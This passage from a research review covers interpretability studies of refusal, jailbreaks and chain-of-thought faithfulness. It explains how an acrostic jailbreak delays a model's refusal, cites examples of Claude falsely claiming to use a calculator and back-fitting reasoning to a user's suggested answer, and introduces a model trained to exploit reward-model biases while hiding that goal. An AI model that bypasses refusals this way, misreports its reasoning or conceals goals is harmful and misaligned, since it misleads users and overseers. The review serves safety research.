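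The edges into a feature add up to its input. Suppose a "harmful request" feature switches on only when its input exceeds 1, and its strength then equals that input. A feature for a dangerous subject has strength 2 and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2. A feature for chat formatting contributes 0.5, and an error node contributes −0.1, which brings the total to 1.6. Without the dangerous-subject feature, the total would be 0.4 and the "harmful request" feature would switch off. Its strength would fall by 1.6, although the edge was only 1.2. An edge therefore measures how much a source feature contributes to the input, which can differ from the effect of removing that source feature.

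Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. They then add up the influence along paths of every length:

$$B = \tilde{A} + \tilde{A}^2 + \tilde{A}^3 + \dots = (I - \tilde{A})^{-1} - I,$$

where $\tilde{A}$ is the matrix of scaled edges. If a danger feature supplies 70% of the input to a harmful-request feature, which supplies half the input to the word "I", that path has an influence of 0.35. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. In one harmless example, this left 55 nodes, while a milder setting left 236. Because the calculation ignores signs, a high influence score doesn't reveal whether a feature promoted the output or opposed it.

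The researchers then group the remaining features by hand, because no automatic method they tried was adequate. They need groups because dictionaries tend to split a concept into many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all twelve. A box labelled "refusal" in a published diagram therefore reflects a human judgement that several features do the same job on the prompt being traced.

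The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the last step is to test it on that model. In the standard example, the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, because the answer changed to the specific one we would expect if it did.

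Most of the tests are coarser. Lindsey and colleagues usually push a whole group of features below zero, which does more than remove the group, and report the range of layers where this has the largest effect. They hold everything else fixed within that range, so the effects on other features automatically match the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which reduces the temptation to fit the explanation to the results.

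### A refusal that requires an inference

In the refusal case, a user asks Claude for an advertisement that recommends cleaning with two household products, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Claude declines. It will write an advertisement for either product alone, so something in the model must respond to the combination rather than to a single forbidden word.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "I", the word Claude usually begins a refusal with. They then ablated the key groups of features in the original model, recorded its most likely answer each time, and used such interventions to get around the refusal. They say the case needs a simple inference, but that inference need not involve any chemistry. Warnings about this pair of products are common, so the model may have learned from them that the two are dangerous together.

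The paper traces a second refusal, of a direct request for instructions to make a weapon, in more detail. The name of the weapon activates features for weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making that weapon, which in turn activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. The request features combine with features for chat formatting to activate a cluster of features for harmful requests and refusals, which makes the model more likely to output "I".

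This path resembles the chain from harm to refusal that Yeo and colleagues found in Gemma and Llama, but it has more intermediate steps. Their harm features could be anything that their search had not classed as refusal, whereas this path separates the subject, the act of making it and the request. The separation matters because in the jailbreak the model represents the subject but not the whole request.

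Both graphs end at the first word of the answer. In Kazei's experiments, the first word determined little of the rest, and the same may be true here. Ablating features and reading the complete answer gives some evidence of how those features affect the rest.

### The general "harmful request" feature

Two graphs are too few to show how Claude refuses in general, so Lindsey and colleagues drew attribution graphs for 200 prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should decline, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. Their output directions clustered weakly into several groups, which suggests that the refusal mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no detector for harm.

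They also looked for connections that do not depend on any particular prompt. The fixed weight $V_{ij}$ between two features comes from their decoder and encoder vectors alone, but many large weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. To filter these out, the researchers multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the earlier feature is active when the later one is:

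$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\;V_{ij}.$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. Two features with a fixed weight of 0.3 between them score zero if they are never active together, while a pair with a weight of only 0.01 scores 0.2 if the earlier feature averages a strength of 20 when the later one is active.

Lindsey and colleagues started from a general harmful-request feature, which responds to many kinds of harmful request, usually in a chat. Working backwards from it, they found features for specific kinds of harm, such as backdoors in computer systems. Most of these specific features respond to ordinary text as well as to conversations. Working forwards, they found refusal features deeper in the model.

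From this they propose that the model learns many separate concepts of harm from ordinary text during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then links these concepts to a general "harmful request" feature, which triggers refusal. This would explain how a model can refuse kinds of request that were rare in its safety training, because anything connected to an existing concept of harm could activate the general feature.

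The connections fit this account, but they are weaker evidence than they may seem. Ameisen and colleagues found that some connections with extremely small fixed weights score highly because the two features they link are so often active together. Features for fraud and for harmful requests would often both be active on requests about fraud, whether or not one causes the other. The score also leaves out connections through attention heads, which must carry the information if the dangerous word and the harmful-request feature are on different tokens.

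Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features, which is further evidence for the hypothesis. But a dictionary has features only for what occurs in its training data, and assistants seldom refuse anything in ordinary documents, so the lack of refusal features doesn't show when the model acquired them. Comparing the same model before and after fine-tuning would be a more direct test. In their discussion of the refusal study, Lindsey and colleagues call their evidence suggestive of the hypothesis. The summary at the start of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is worded more firmly, citing "evidence that the model constructs" the general feature during fine-tuning.

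Lindsey and colleagues' CLT was trained on a mixture of pretraining and fine-tuning data. A dictionary trained only on ordinary text might contain features for specific harms but lack the general feature that connects them to refusal.

### An acrostic jailbreak, step by step

The jailbreak hides the name of a weapon in the first letters of the words in a phrase, then asks the model to put the letters together and explain how to make what they spell. Claude 3.5 Haiku spells out the name and begins to comply, then breaks off and declines. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why it did not refuse at once and why it refused when it did.

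The model's first word is the name of the weapon, but the attribution graph shows no step in which the model works out the subject before answering. For each word of the phrase, separate features extract the first letter and promote an output with that letter in the right place. These contributions combine into the complete name only in the output probabilities. No feature for the weapon is active beforehand, so the path that produced the direct refusal lacks its input. The model also has about a 10% chance of getting the end of the name wrong, which is consistent with assembling the letters without representing the word.

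Once the model has written the name, the weapon features can respond to it because the word is now part of the text, but the model still does not refuse. The graphs for the next few words mostly show copying and grammar, with no strong path towards refusal. Two features related to harmful requests or refusal are active on the name, but only at about 30% and 10% of the maximum they reach on the direct request.

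An attribution graph includes only active features, so it does not show why the other refusal features are inactive. The same problem affects refusals of questions about unfamiliar people. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The graph of a confident answer may omit the suppressed features, even though the answer depends on them being off. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing a question about a famous athlete with the same question about an unknown name. When they activated the "known answer" features for the unknown name, the model named a seemingly random sport.

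Comparing the jailbreak with the direct request suggested that the model had features for the weapon and for a request for instructions, but had not combined them into a request to make the weapon. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues took a feature for making the weapon, which normally became active a few words after the weapon's name, and activated it on the name itself. Harmful-request features became active, and the model could refuse immediately.

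As a comparison, they activated features for the weapon's name in general contexts. This raised the probability of refusal from negligible to 6%, and refusal sometimes came earlier, but no strength they tried made it the most likely answer. The difference supports their explanation, since strengthening the subject alone was not enough. However, they activated the "making" feature at ten times its later strength, so the experiment shows that the feature can trigger a refusal on that word, but not that its natural strength would have been enough.

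The model then restates the request in its own words, which supplies the missing combination. Features for making the weapon reach about 80% of the strength they have on the direct request. The chance of an immediate refusal is still only about 5%, because the model has already begun a sentence that leads into instructions. One word later, about 30% of completions still avoid giving specific instructions. After the next word, the model nearly always continues until the end of the sentence or clause. Lindsey and colleagues checked this by examining the plausible alternatives at each position.

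After the first sentence, the model begins to refuse with the word "However". Features for harmful requests and features for the start of a new sentence together promote this word. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the need to finish a grammatical sentence had delayed a refusal that was otherwise ready. The probabilities are consistent with this, but also with a more general tendency to continue an answer the way it began.

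The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it misses the main way the new-sentence features affect the refusal. When the researchers set these features to zero and held attention fixed, the model mostly dropped "However" and refused directly with "I". When they let attention change as well, the model went on complying. The graph alone would suggest that the features affect only the wording of the refusal.

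The late refusal also helps explain why *HARC* found that, in other jailbreaks, harm and refusal signals sometimes became strong only while a model was writing its answer. In the jailbreak traced here, the model's own text activated the features that the prompt had not. Lindsey and colleagues expect other jailbreaks to work differently, and nothing in this example would apply to a role-play attack that states the harmful request openly.

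Both the refusal and the jailbreak were also chosen from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but that estimate covers all the behaviours they studied, so it does not show how often the method works on refusals. They present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist. Prompts that yield a clear graph may differ systematically from the rest, for example because the model relies less on attention to process them or because their language is more ordinary.

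In one failed case, Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why the model refused a scrambled-letter request for malicious software. Refusal features were active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features. The CLT probably reconstructs such text badly because its training data contained little like it. This is a serious weakness for work on jailbreaks, since many attacks depend on unusual text.

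### Different mechanisms with the same output

Even a clear graph may describe a computation that the original model does not perform. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model has to complete an analogy between capitals and countries. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a path of seven steps, all through features for Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduces these steps to features at the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it hides a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other from layer to layer. If harmful-request and refusal features strengthened each other in the same way, a CLT graph could show a single step from one to the other.

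Ameisen and colleagues measured mechanistic faithfulness by making the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew substantially over later layers, particularly in the size of the effects. A graph is therefore a more reliable guide to a feature's effect on nearby layers than to a long path from a word in the prompt to a refusal.

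The graphs predict how one feature affects another better than these results might suggest. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first in the original model. That is high enough to help choose promising candidates for experiments, but too low to trust every connection in a diagram.

Feature labels can also be wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled some features by relying on examples of text. They had labelled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, but it represents adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. No such complete check exists for refusal. The researchers suspect that a label like "harmful request" covers features with several roles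 at different depths, so the path from harm to refusal may be more complicated than it looks in the diagrams.

### Later work on attention and open models

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain where attention heads look. Before normalisation, the score that a head gives to a pair of tokens is

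$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,x_k,$$

where $x_q$ is the activation of the token that receives information and $x_k$ the activation of the token that may supply it. If an SAE writes each activation as a sum of features, a constant and an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs of these parts. Researchers can then list the pairs that contributed most. The method also records how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

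In one test, the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed only that the letter "B" in the question promoted the answer "B". The new method found attention heads that respond to features marking a correct answer. When the researchers weakened these features on option B and activated them on another option, the model's choice shifted toward that option. They could not trace how the model had identified the right year, because error nodes obscured the path.

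Another test shows that the crucial step can happen in attention. The model answers "Yes" if asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" if asked whether it is red. The features on the word "banana" that fed into the two answers differed somewhat, but not in a way that explained the different answers. The answers differed because one set of attention heads attends when a property fits the object, and another set attends when it does not. A graph without the heads would have shown the connections but not this comparison.

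The same analysis could test the explanation of the acrostic jailbreak by showing why the heads failed to combine the weapon with the request for instructions. Kamath and colleagues' examples include no refusal or jailbreak, so that part of the account is still a hypothesis. To track individual heads, they replaced transcoders with SAEs at every layer, which makes connections through the MLPs nonlinear. They also have no automatic way to find cases where a head ignored one token because another had a higher score, which might matter for a request that the model overlooks.

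Access to the method has improved more than the evidence on refusal. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for open models. According to its PyPI page, *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs and lets users change features to test them. Researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia. But the Qwen-3 and Gemma 3 circuits mentioned earlier concerned planning and a harmless acronym, not refusal. Computing time is also an obstacle to training CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one H100 processor for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for the 9B model, even with dictionaries much smaller than the one used for Claude.

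Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, used attribution graphs to study a prompt that a model partly complied with. Raising one feature in the graph produced a strong refusal. Raising a group of labelled features that feed into it produced only a partial refusal with more disclaimers, and raising the group further made the output unintelligible. The group's effect may have been weaker because it supplied too little of the first feature's input, much of which came from error nodes. The experiment showed that the first feature can cause a refusal but did not establish what normally activates it.

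## Checking written reasoning against internal features

A chain of thought is a model's written account of how it reached an answer. Researchers can compare that account with an attribution graph, but few studies have done so. Most evidence on faithfulness comes instead from experiments that change the prompt or the written steps and observe the answer.

### Tests that use only text

In the most common test, a researcher asks a model a question, then asks it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is B". If the answer changes to B and the chain of thought never mentions the hint, the text has probably left out something that affected the answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B answered a mathematics problem with E. After a hint towards B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B without mentioning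 the hint.

Models trained to reason at length before answering seem to do better on this test, but they still fail it often. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises a study in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without such training. That study tested only one kind of hint, an answer suggested by the user, on one benchmark. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that reasoning models disclosed hints at low rates. Other researchers found unfaithful reasoning in responses to ordinary prompts with no planted hint.

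An answer that changes after a hint is weaker evidence of the hint's influence than it looks, because models usually generate text partly at random. Angdembay and colleagues collected 255 cases in which Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B got a mathematics problem wrong, then answered correctly after a hint without mentioning it. The models solved 59% of these problems when asked once more without the hint, so some of the changes that seem to be caused by the hint may be due to chance. A hint can also affect the answer through the written steps without being mentioned in them, so its omission does not show that the steps had no effect.

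A second kind of test removes steps. If the answer depends on the written reasoning, deleting a step should change how likely the answer is:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big|\,P(a \mid \text{all steps}) - P(a \mid \text{all steps except } i)\,\big|,$$

where $a$ is the model's answer and $T$ the number of steps. A high score is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning.

Angdembay and colleagues tested this score on FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of about 1,300 chains of thought from four models that human annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. They measured agreement by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfaithful text as more suspicious than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The step-removal score reached 0.35 on the 633 texts where they could test it, which means it rated the faithful text as more suspicious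 in about two-thirds of pairs. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while a derivation written to fit a given answer no longer leads to it.

Marking every wrong answer as unfaithful scored 0.70, better than any of the tested metrics. Of the 340 texts labelled unfaithful, 69% ended in a wrong answer, though this may be partly because the annotators could probably see which answers were wrong. A language model that read the question and the reasoning scored higher, at 0.78. It scored 0.83 on correct answers but only 0.68 on wrong ones, where most of the unfaithful reasoning was.

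All these tests can detect only influences that the experimenter thinks to vary. A hint test, for example, can reveal the influence of the planted hint but no other. A test of internal features could in principle trace an answer's source in a single run, and distinguish a step the model computed from one it filled in afterwards.

### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues compared written reasoning with internal features in three short calculations, using the same method as for the refusal and the jailbreak. In the first, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64. Its written steps included taking the square root of 64, and the attribution graph showed the same calculation producing the 8, so on this evidence the written step was faithful.

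In the second example, the model needed the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which is false regardless of what the graph shows, because it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model was probably guessing. That conclusion is less certain, because the graph is known to be incomplete and could have missed a calculation. They also point out that the model might have favoured some digits on statistical grounds, since the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1.

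In the third case, Claude had to calculate the same cosine and then multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 combined with features for 5 and for dividing by 5, leading to features for 0.8. Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer to the intermediate value that would produce it, but wrote as if it had calculated the cosine directly.

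The researchers then tested the backward path on the original model. Suppressing any group of features on the path weakened the groups after it. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's answer away from 0.8, so that answer depended on both the user's suggestion and the upcoming multiplication.

They also changed the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever number the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, the model still computed 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This comparison needs no access to features, and it would have been enough to show that only the cosine answer depended on the suggestion. The graph also shows the path from the suggestion to the written number, which changing the suggestion could not reveal.

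The invented value happens to be correct to one decimal place if the angle is in radians, because the cosine of 23423 is then about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8. Someone checking the step to that precision would have passed it.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the examples as somewhat artificial. They also had a clear guess about what they would find, whereas someone auditing a model may not know which influence to look for. The graph also does not explain why the model used the suggestion, because it takes attention patterns as given. Kamath and colleagues' later method for tracing attention might fill this gap, but they did not apply it to this case.

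A more practical use would be a classifier that recognises unfaithful reasoning from its graph without anyone having to inspect it. Lindsey and colleagues raise this as an open question. The main attempt so far to classify reasoning by its graphs aims to predict whether a step is correct, not whether it is faithful.

### Predicting errors from the shape of a graph

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, call their method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, or CRV. (They are not the group that separated harmfulness from refusal.) It has four stages:

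1. Train a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and put the transcoders in place of the MLPs. Each has 131,072 features, of which at most 128 are active on a token.
2. Draw an attribution graph for each written step, at the step's last token, and keep the nodes and connections responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output.
3. Reduce the graph to a fixed list of numbers. Some describe the whole graph, such as how many features it contains and how uncertain the model is about the next token. Others describe the nodes, such as how strongly features are active and in which layers. The rest describe the connections, such as how dense they are and how short the path is from the prompt to the output.
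4. Train a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the step is correct. The classifier is a series of small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors of those before it.

The researchers used three tasks: evaluating Boolean expressions, evaluating arithmetic expressions, and solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For the first two, they kept only steps on which a larger language model and an automatic check agreed. For GSM8K, they relied on the language model alone. They also discarded every step after the first error in a chain, because a later step can be correct arithmetic applied to a wrong number.

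The table gives the AUROC for detecting incorrect steps. Each of the first four rows shows results for a CRV classifier trained on the named task. The last row gives the best result on each task from ten simpler methods, which include two probes on the model's activations and several measures of the model's uncertainty.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
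| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best simpler method | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

CRV beat every simpler method when trained and tested on the same task. On a new task it usually did worse than the best simpler method, and in two cases worse than guessing, so it seems to learn what errors look like in one kind of problem. A classifier trained on all three tasks worked on each of them, but this does not show that it would work on a fourth.

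Even the arithmetic result would be hard to use in practice, because only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were incorrect. To catch 95% of incorrect steps, the classifier also has to flag 37% of correct ones, so among 10,000 steps it would catch 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,700 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a scientific instrument and say that it takes too much computation for routine checking.

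Zhao and colleagues describe the graphs as execution traces of the model's reasoning, but this is doubtful because of where the graphs are drawn. An attribution graph explains the model's output at one token. A graph drawn at the last token of "7 * 14 = 98" explains what the model writes after 98, not how it arrived at 98. Zhao and colleagues also tried drawing graphs just before each step, which lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.86 on arithmetic and from 0.76 to 0.69 on Boolean expressions, and made no difference on GSM8K. Those graphs explain the first token of the step, so neither position covers the tokens on which the model writes its result.

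The shape of the graph also matters less than the method's name suggests. Leaving out the measures of connections lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out the strength and influence of the nodes lowered it to 0.88.

#### Correcting two errors

In two cases, Zhao and colleagues used the graph to find a feature and corrected the model's mistake by changing it. One problem was (7*((5+9)+7)). Llama added 5 and 9 correctly, then multiplied 14 by 7 when it should have added 7. CRV flagged the step, and the graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model wrote "Add 7 to the result" and reached the correct answer, 147. In the other case, the model mishandled a minus sign in front of a bracket, and amplifying a multiplication feature led it to the correct answer.

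These interventions show that the chosen features can change the course of a calculation. However, the first feature was in the last layer, where it can affect only the choice of the next token. The original step began with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add". Suppressing the feature may simply have made the word "Multiply" less likely, so that the model wrote "Add" and then added. Kazei found a similar effect with a feature that promoted the first word of an admission of ignorance.

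#### Correct steps and faithful steps

CRV predicts whether a step is correct, not whether it is faithful. When Llama wrote that it multiplied 7 by 14, the step was wrong, but it appears to have been a faithful report of what the model did, because suppressing a multiplication feature stopped the multiplication. A perfect error detector would still flag that step. The same detector could pass Claude's answer of 0.8 for the cosine, which was roughly right but unfaithful.

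The same applies to a hint that points to the right answer. All of Angdembay and colleagues' 255 hinted cases end in a correct answer, and many may contain no incorrect step. Graphs of invented steps may also differ from graphs of computed ones, but we cannot tell from Zhao and colleagues' labels.

### Comparing answers with and without reasoning

Another approach compares a model's features when it answers directly with its features when it reasons first. Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2025), trained a separate SAE for each condition. They then patched features from the run with a chain of thought into the run without one and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. A rise shows that the features can affect direct answers, but not that direct answers normally depend on them.

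Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, reversed the experiment by removing features. They used one SAE for both conditions, so that a feature means the same thing in each. For every question they recorded the features active at the answer position when the model answered directly, and again after it had written out its reasoning. They called the features active in both runs the shared set, $S$, and subtracted these from the activation $r$ in the direct run:

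$$r' = r - \sum_{i \in S} a_i\,d_i, \qquad \Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid r) - P(\hat{y} \mid r').$$

Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9, and removing the shared features lowers this to 0.3, then $\Delta p$ is 0.6. Wang and colleagues treat a high $\Delta p$ as evidence that the chain of thought is faithful.

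The researchers tested five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on four sets of questions, using SAEs from Llama Scope, Gemma Scope and Qwen-Scope. Removing the shared features usually lowered the answer's probability substantially. Removing an equal number of features active in only one run had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the removed vector. The shared features therefore account for most of what the SAE can explain about the direct answer.

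The overlap in features between the two runs poorly predicted this effect. A high $\Delta p$ was only 8% more likely when the overlap was above the median, so a study that reported only the overlap would have missed the effect.

The effect was generally largest in the middle to late layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B it could differ by 0.3 between neighbouring layers. Changing the SAE's width or sparsity mattered less, with correlations above 0.8 between the results. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the highest value or the average across layers, but the two measures could rank a pair of models in opposite orders, and neither follows from the definition of faithfulness.

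A more basic problem is that $\Delta p$ can mismeasure faithfulness in either direction. Suppose a prompt contains a hint, and the model copies it whether or not it writes out any reasoning. Features for the hint could be active in both runs, and removing them would make the answer less likely. $\Delta p$ would then be high even though the model had made up its derivation. If a model instead solves a hard problem by working through the steps but can only guess when it answers directly, the two runs may share few features, and $\Delta p$ would be low even though the model relied on the written steps.

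Wang and colleagues included only questions on which the model gave the same answer in both runs. This keeps them from confusing faithfulness with the benefit of reasoning, but it excludes cases in which the reasoning changed the answer. They also read features only at the answer position, so the method tests only whether the two runs rely on the same features at that point. It does not compare individual written steps with the computation behind them.

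One of their case studies does compare the features with the written reasoning. Gemma 2 9B answered a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, and automatic labels described the shared features at each layer. Early layers had features for the topic, and later ones had features for examination-style text and logical observations. Some of these matched what the model had written. But some shared features with a large effect on the answer matched nothing in the reasoning, and parts of the reasoning matched none of the most active features. This could mean that the text was incomplete or the labels were poor.

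### Whether reasoning features track reasoning

A feature that is active only while a model reasons would help researchers judge whether a chain of thought is faithful. If the feature stayed inactive while the model wrote out a derivation, that would suggest the derivation did not reflect actual reasoning. Several groups have looked for such features by comparing feature activity on chains of thought with activity on other text. Galichin and colleagues (2025) did so in a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. They listed words associated with reasoning and chose the features that were selectively active on them.

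A search for reasoning features can mistakenly pick out features that only represent words such as "wait", "but" and "let", which are common in chains of thought. Amplifying one of these features might even make the model reason for longer, because models tend to reconsider after writing "wait".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparse training makes such mistakes likely. They assume that an activation during reasoning consists of a fixed direction for a typical word and a remainder, which is spread over many directions because the same argument can take many forms. Suppose the word has strength 1 and the remainder has length 1, spread equally over 100 directions, so that its strength in each is 0.1. With a penalty of $\lambda$ on the sum of strengths, the best sparse description lowers every strength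 by $\lambda/2$, or to zero if the strength is smaller than that. If $\lambda$ is 0.4, the word's strength falls to 0.8 and the remainder's strength falls to zero in every direction.

If the remainder varies at random instead of being equally spread, Ma and colleagues show that the share of its squared length that survives is on average at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b},$$

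where $n$ is the number of directions and $b$ sets the typical length of the remainder. For the numbers in the example, this is about 5%. The calculation assumes a dictionary with one feature for each direction. A trained SAE might do better by learning features for common combinations, and Ma and colleagues offer the theory only as a motivation for their experiments.

#### Inserting typical words

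The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, the researchers ranked features by how much more active they were on chains of thought than on ordinary web text, and took the top 100. They then found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. If a feature represents reasoning, inserting these words should do little to activate it.

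Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, including some with only a small increase. For Gemma 3 and the DeepSeek model, 23% to 66% of the features had a large increase. Ma and colleagues also tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest effect, which makes a positive result more likely.

Galichin and colleagues had trained the SAE used for the DeepSeek model partly on long reasoning texts, so a lack of suitable training data is an unlikely explanation. On chains of thought about mathematics, 77 of the top 100 features responded to the inserted words, 46 of them strongly. On chains of thought about general questions, 59 responded, 25 of them strongly.

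#### Searching for counterexamples

The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to help examine 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words. The model received the examples that activated a feature most strongly and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote non-reasoning text that fitted the proposed pattern, and paraphrases of chains of thought. The non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half its maximum on reasoning, and a paraphrase counted if the feature's activation nearly vanished.

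None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal style of a worked solution. These features were also active on other text in that style, but not on reasoning that avoided it.

This is strong evidence against labelling such features "reasoning", but the test is very strict. To pass, a feature had to respond to reasoning in general and not to its usual wording, and a capable model had to find no exceptions in up to ten attempts. A feature for one kind of inference might be useful and still fail. It would help to know how many features with uncontroversial labels, such as one for a programming language, would pass the same search. The web text differed from the chains of thought in subject as well as in reasoning, so the original ranking may have favoured features for mathematics.

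The researchers also ran a small test in which they amplified three of the top features in Gemma 3 12B, and found no improvement on two difficult benchmarks. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but some were large. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. These drops look more like the result of damaging the model than evidence about what the features represent.

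Ma and colleagues do not rule out that SAEs contain information about reasoning, which may be distributed over many features or mixed with typical wording in a single feature. But a feature that responds to wording is a poor check on faithfulness, because invented reasoning can use the same words as real reasoning. For example, a feature for "we are given" would be as active on a derivation constructed to reach a hinted answer as on a real one.

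### Tests against labelled unfaithful reasoning

The most direct way to evaluate an internal test is to apply it to reasoning already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Very few studies have done this with sparse features. Shen and colleagues, who also built FaithCoT-Bench, come closest with a 2026 detector that traces a circuit for each sentence and measures how far the circuits differ from the written reasoning. Most other researchers who used labelled examples in 2026 trained probes on whole activations.

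Activations appear to contain information about whether a model fitted its reasoning to a hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that probes applied to activations after the chain of thought detected this better than monitors that read the text. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as those monitors, so at least part of the signal was already present at the end of the prompt.

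Angdembay and colleagues trained linear probes on the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench, using the activation at the end of each answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe distinguished unfaithful from faithful reasoning among wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.67. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe did so among correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.70. The other two combinations of model and answer type gave no reliable result, and one of them had only 26 unfaithful examples. Probes trained on wrong answers did not work on correct ones, or vice versa. These results do not support the idea of a single feature for unfaithful reasoning, but the samples are too small to show that unfaithfulness in wrong answers differs inside the model from unfaithfulness in correct ones.

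Results also depend on how the unfaithful examples were produced. Researchers can easily produce unfaithful reasoning by giving a model an answer and telling it to write a justification. Probes could recognise such texts in all seven models that Angdembay and colleagues tried, but were no better than guessing on the human labels. Probes trained on answers changed by a hint did somewhat better. In Llama, they reached an average AUROC of 0.62 across layers on wrong answers. In Qwen, they failed with hints from mathematics problems but worked with hints from logic questions. A feature that distinguished justifications written on instruction from real solutions might therefore be of little use for studying unfaithful reasoning that arises without instruction.

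Internal tests may be most useful alongside an evaluation of the written reasoning. On Llama's wrong answers, the ratings of the language-model judge and the probe were almost uncorrelated, and combining them gave a modest but significant improvement over the judge alone. That result comes from 144 examples in one model, and the probe was trained on activations, not sparse features. Researchers would have to test sparse features on the same examples and compare them with the probe to show that the features add anything here.

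## Feature analysis in audits of trained and released models

The tests of written reasoning examine one answer at a time, whereas an audit looks for a general tendency that a model's statements do not reveal. Audit methods are hard to evaluate on ordinary models because nobody knows what there is to find. In 2025 Marks and colleagues therefore trained a model to have a hidden goal that they had chosen.

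### A model trained to hide its goal

Developers often train chat models with a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers in place of a human judge. Reward models have biases, which a chat model can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents about a fictional study that listed such biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on some of the biases and held others back as a test. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its motives when asked.

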